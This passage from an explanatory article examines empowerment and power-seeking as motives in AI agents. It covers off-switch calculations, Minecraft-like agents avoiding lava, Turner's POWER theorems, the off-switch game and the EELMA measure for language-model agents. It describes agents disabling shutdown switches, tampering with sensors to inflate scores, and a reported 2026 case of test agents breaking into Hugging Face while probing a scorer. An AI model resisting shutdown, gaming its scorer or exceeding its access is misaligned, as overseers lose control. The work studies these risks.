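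A temporary shutdown reduces empowerment less than a permanent one. An agent on the open grid that loses one of its five steps can still reach 41 of the usual 61 cells, so its empowerment falls only from 5.93 to 5.36 bits. But if the pause lasts beyond the horizon, empowerment falls as much as it would in a permanent shutdown.

The overseer might instead follow a rule and switch the robot off only if it brings about one of three forbidden outcomes. Those three outcomes now all end in the same state, "off". The robot can therefore reach six distinct outcomes, the five permitted ones and "off", which gives it 2.58 bits of empowerment. Because empowerment measures what the robot could do, the rule reduces it by 0.42 bits even if the robot would never break the rule. The robot therefore has a motive to stop the overseer from enforcing the rule.

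Even so, a predictable shutdown rule reduces the robot's empowerment less than an erratic overseer would. A robot that chose evenly among its eight actions would trigger the rule 37.5% of the time. If the overseer switched it off at random that often, the robot would have only 1.88 bits of empowerment.

A switch that only the robot can press has the opposite effect. "Off" becomes a ninth outcome for the robot to choose, so its empowerment rises to $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The robot would still not press the switch, because doing so would leave it with no empowerment.

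### Building, digging and avoiding lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) reports self-protection of this kind in a simulated world inspired by Minecraft. The agent could walk, pick up one block at a time, and put it down or destroy it. For each available action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. The agent had an exact model of its world but no instruction to build anything or to stay alive.

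The same controller ran three different bodies for 1,000 turns each, in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high. Earth filled the lowest five layers.

| Body | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Climbs one block at a time | Digs down, then builds staircases to the upper levels |
| Cannot climb | Stays on the surface and changes very little |
| Flies | Digs out the middle of the world and destroys the blocks |

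The agent that could not climb avoided digging because it could not have got back up. Its count still included the places it could have reached by digging, just as the robot's empowerment includes outcomes the robot would never choose. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only places from which the agent can return.

They also calculated how well each finished world would suit the other bodies. The climbing and flying agents each built a world that gave them more empowerment than it would have given the other. The flying agent treated earth as an obstacle and removed ground that a climber could have used. An agent can therefore reduce another's options without a motive to harm it, because its calculation of empowerment does not include those options.

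In the second experiment, a stream of lava cut the climbing agent off from the larger part of its world. Touching the lava killed the agent, and its commands then no longer moved it. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed within 50 turns. It only chose the next action with the highest count each time, though the sequence looked planned. Carrying a block gave it more options, and so did putting the block down as a bridge.

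In the third experiment, lava spread across the world every five turns. The agent reacted little at first, because the lava cut off very few of the places it could reach. As the lava came closer, the agent most often put down a block to stand on as an island. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

With no deaths in 50 trials, the true death rate could still be as high as about 6%. Salge and colleagues also acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would have taught an agent to avoid it. But the penalty would not have produced the rest of the behaviour, such as continuing to dig tunnels once the agent was safe. The lava is only a partial stand-in for an overseer, since it spreads without responding to what the agent does. As with the bicycle, the agent avoided death because the designers had made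 death permanent and given the agent a model that included it.

### Where the motive weakens or goes astray

A threat beyond the horizon does not affect the calculation. Suppose an overseer will switch the robot off in 20 steps and the robot computes 15-step empowerment. For the first few steps, its empowerment is the same as if there were no switch, and by the time it drops, the robot may have lost its chance to respond. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of its empowerment would respond earlier, because the sum includes those later states. Sampling can also miss places the agent can reach. If one random sequence in 1,000 reaches a place, a sample of 1,000 sequences misses it about 37% of the time, so the agent may not react when it loses access to that place.

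At some point, more power also stops increasing empowerment. If the robot's sensors have only eight possible readings and it can already produce all of them reliably, extra motors, money or computers cannot raise its empowerment above 3 bits. A long horizon has a similar effect, as in the maze, where empowerment is flat across positions at 100 steps. This limits the robot's motive to acquire things, but it still has a motive to keep what it has, since it still loses 0.6 bits to the overseer's switch. It might also want more resources to protect what it has.

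Empowerment also gives the agent no reason to use its control for anything. Some of the agents on islands stood on a single block and did nothing. A robot that had disabled its off switch might likewise stand still indefinitely. It would be less dangerous than a robot with a harmful goal, but its overseers still couldn't turn it off.

Hiding the switch from the robot's sensors would not remove its motive to avoid shutdown. Empowerment includes only control that the agent can sense, as with the pushable box, but a shutdown would still prevent the eight outcomes that the robot can sense. The motive disappears only if the robot's model of the world leaves out shutdown itself.

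An agent with a wrong model acts on its subjective empowerment, which is the empowerment it calculates from that model. A robot that believes the switch is broken calculates that it has 3 bits when it really has 2.4, so it leaves the switch alone. A robot that wrongly believes a certain button disables the switch may use resources to press it and gain nothing. Relying on a robot's belief that the switch is broken is risky, because the robot may discover its mistake. Salge and colleagues give one reason why some mistakes last. An agent may avoid an unfamiliar place because its model predicts unreliable results there, and so never learn that it could have had good control.

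Finally, the agent may be able to raise its score by changing its sensors. Suppose the robot has 64 commands that lead to its eight outcomes, and it can attach a recorder that shows which command it gave. It then has 64 distinguishable results and a score of 6 bits, with no more influence over the outside world. The recorder adds 3 bits, five times as much as disabling the switch. The agent can also do both. Once its score is 6 bits, the 20% risk of shutdown lowers its expected score by 1.2 bits instead of 0.6, so disabling the switch becomes worthwhile at half the previous threshold.

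### Power as a means to other goals

An agent may also try to stay in control even if it isn't rewarded for empowerment. The usual example, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes to Stuart Russell, is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Staying on is useful for most other goals too. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that the same intermediate aims are useful for many different goals.

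Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward an agent could earn from $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change its current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

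One can compute POWER for the robot with the switch. Suppose the reward of each outcome, including "off", is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot stays in whichever outcome it reaches. The best of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average. (The values are illustrations.)

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is off | 0 | 0.500 |
| Overseer switches it off 20% of the time | 2.40 | 0.811 |
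| Three of the eight outcomes trigger shutdown | 2.58 | 0.857 |
| Eight outcomes and no switch | 3.00 | 0.889 |
| The robot has its own switch | 3.17 | 0.900 |

The two measures rank these situations in the same order, but they can disagree when actions are unreliable. The robot described earlier could wait near two rooms it never misses or three rooms it reaches with 80% accuracy. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is higher near the three rooms (0.675 compared with 0.667), but empowerment is higher near the two rooms (1 bit compared with 0.66). Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment does not.

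POWER also depends on which rewards are likely. If the only possible reward is for being off, the "off" state has the most POWER, but its empowerment is zero whatever the reward. Empowerment depends instead on the agent's sensors. POWER doesn't depend on them because Turner and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state of its world.

Turner and colleagues' main results concern optimal agents. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. The robot has nine possible final states, including "off". If all nine rewards differ, "off" has the highest reward in one ninth of the reassignments, and an agent that maximises its average reward avoids shutdown in the rest. They prove a general version of this for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They apply it to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over"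 state and surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. Under most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's score.

Here, "most" means most reassignments, all weighted equally, but designers do not choose rewards that way. The results also assume an optimal agent in a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjecture that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them. They also give an example in which gaining POWER would be a detour for most rewards, so the tendency to seek power has exceptions.

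The two motives differ once a task is over. A robot that wants only to deliver one cup of coffee has no reason to resist shutdown afterwards, but one that maximises empowerment still does, because control is its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent could move from the first kind of motive to the second. For example, people may want the agent to shut down and reward it in training for steps towards shutdown. If it mistakes those steps for the goal, it may stay on to keep taking them.

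A case from July 2026 suggests that agents can seek general capabilities nobody asked them to acquire. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a September interview that the agents had also worked to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to them. This behaviour fits the account of power as a means and does not require a reward for empowerment.

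### Whether an agent will pursue what is useful to it

Philosophers have objected that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the literature often conflates: that power helps with many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the power-seeking theorems establish the strongest claim.

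*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies a similar objection to shutdown. Agents usually have several goals, and an action that helps with one may not be best for all of them together. If a robot wants to tidy a room and obey its owner, staying on helps it tidy, but once the owner tells it to shut down, staying on means disobeying. Predicting what the robot will do requires knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

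These objections are much weaker against an agent whose only reward is empowerment. If training actually gave it that goal, staying in control is already part of what it pursues, so there is no need to argue that it would pursue control because control is useful. The objections do apply when empowerment is a bonus on top of other rewards. The robot with the switch disables it only if $\beta$ is above the threshold, which rises with the value of whatever the robot would give up. A motive to disable one switch also doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower humanity. That would depend on its horizon, its sensors and what it was able to do.

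Some agents have a positive reason to leave their off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that is unsure whether its planned action is good, and a human who can switch it off. If the human decides rationally, the robot never gains by disabling the switch. Disabling it leaves the robot strictly worse off if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2.5, and only the human knows which. Without the switch, acting is worth 0.3 on average. With the switch, the human stops the harmful actions and the average rises to 0.8. Disabling the switch lowers the average task reward by 0.5, as in the earlier example, so a robot that maximizes only task reward will not disable it. If an empowerment bonus with a weight above 0.83 is added, the robot will disable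 the switch.

The robot in this game benefits from the human's judgement because its reward depends on something the human knows. The reward of a pure empowerment maximiser does not depend on what the human wants, so the agent learns nothing useful from a decision to switch it off. Even in the original game, the robot's incentive to allow shutdown weakens as it becomes more confident that its action is good.

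An agent that wants to keep control does not have to take it from everyone else. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents disempower others. Christov-Moore and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that agents in a shared, dangerous world can reach more futures together than alone, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will protect other agents' ability to act. In their view, restricting others may bring short-term gains but leaves everyone more vulnerable. They propose a reinforcement-learning framework for studying the idea.

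The argument works best for abilities that both sides benefit from. If the robot needs repairs, it has a reason to keep its overseer healthy and well equipped. It has no similar reason to preserve the overseer's ability to switch it off, because that ability lowers its empowerment. Needing help would give the robot a reason to preserve the switch only if the overseer made the switch a condition of further help and the robot could not get that help elsewhere.

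### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

If control can be useful to agents with many different goals, it would help to measure how much they gain as they act. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method for language-model agents, which read text and respond with actions such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. For each action $a$ in state $s$, they estimate

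$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(s^+ \mid s,a)}{p(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

where $s^+$ is the state at a random later time. The value is high if the action leads to a different future from the one the agent's usual behaviour would lead to. Averaging over the agent's own actions and the states it visits gives its effective empowerment.

This is hard to calculate by counting when states are described in text, because different sentences can describe the same state. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two outcomes. The method, called EELMA, first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. It then estimates the effect of each action by contrastive learning, as Myers and colleagues' assistant did. It uses only records of what the agents saw and did, not their goals or rewards.

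Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's estimates ranked states similarly to the known exact values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Rewording the observations had little effect on accuracy in the grid world. In one Tower of Hanoi comparison, however, the average estimate after rewording was only 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295 bits, so the method does not always correct for differences in wording.

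Agents with higher empowerment also tended to earn more reward in these games. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, average empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance fell too. They then used WebArena, a set of realistic websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service with software tools. The models were from 2024 and 2025.

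| Setting | Relation between empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|
| GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites | Strong, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shopping site | No clear relation |
| Airline customer service | Larger models had more of both |
| Retail customer service | Smaller models had more empowerment but earned less reward |

The failures have different explanations. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. In the retail tasks, all the models did very badly, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Each message depended on the command, so the estimator counted this dependence as control.

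The correlation was only 0.39 across all 16 combinations of model and website, and 0.71 across the six in customer service. Both correlations were higher than those for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but with so few cases, either could easily be due to chance. The evidence that empowerment tracks general ability is therefore much stronger in the games than in the realistic settings.

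In the experiment most relevant to control, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop administration site, so agents had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Averaged by task, entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits and entering invalid ones scored −0.094, a negative value that reflects estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames. Nobody had labelled the login as important, which suggests that the method could help to find moments when an agent gains access to something.

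A high empowerment score does not show that the agent sought access for its own sake. The agents needed to log in to do their tasks, and the standard prompt gave them the address of the page with the passwords. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, had surprisingly high empowerment on the Reddit tasks because it left the test site in about 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" but also attribute it to confusion between the two sites. They say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. One test for power-seeking would be to make the password irrelevant to the task and check whether the agent still looked for it.

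A low score is not reassuring either, because the formula compares each action with what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent at the login page enters the right password a fraction $q$ of the time, and success and failure lead to completely different futures. A successful login scores $-\log_2 q$, which is 1 bit if the agent succeeds half the time, about 0.07 bits if it succeeds 95% of the time, and zero if it always succeeds. An agent that took control at every opportunity could therefore score lower than one that did so occasionally. A monitor would need to compare the action with alternatives the agent never takes, which requires potential empowerment or experiments that change the action.

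EELMA measures the empowerment of models that companies had already trained for other purposes, and does not train them to seek it. The studies that reward an agent for its own empowerment were mostly run in simulation, and none describes a deployed system trained that way. Such a system could still exist, because companies do not publish all their training objectives.
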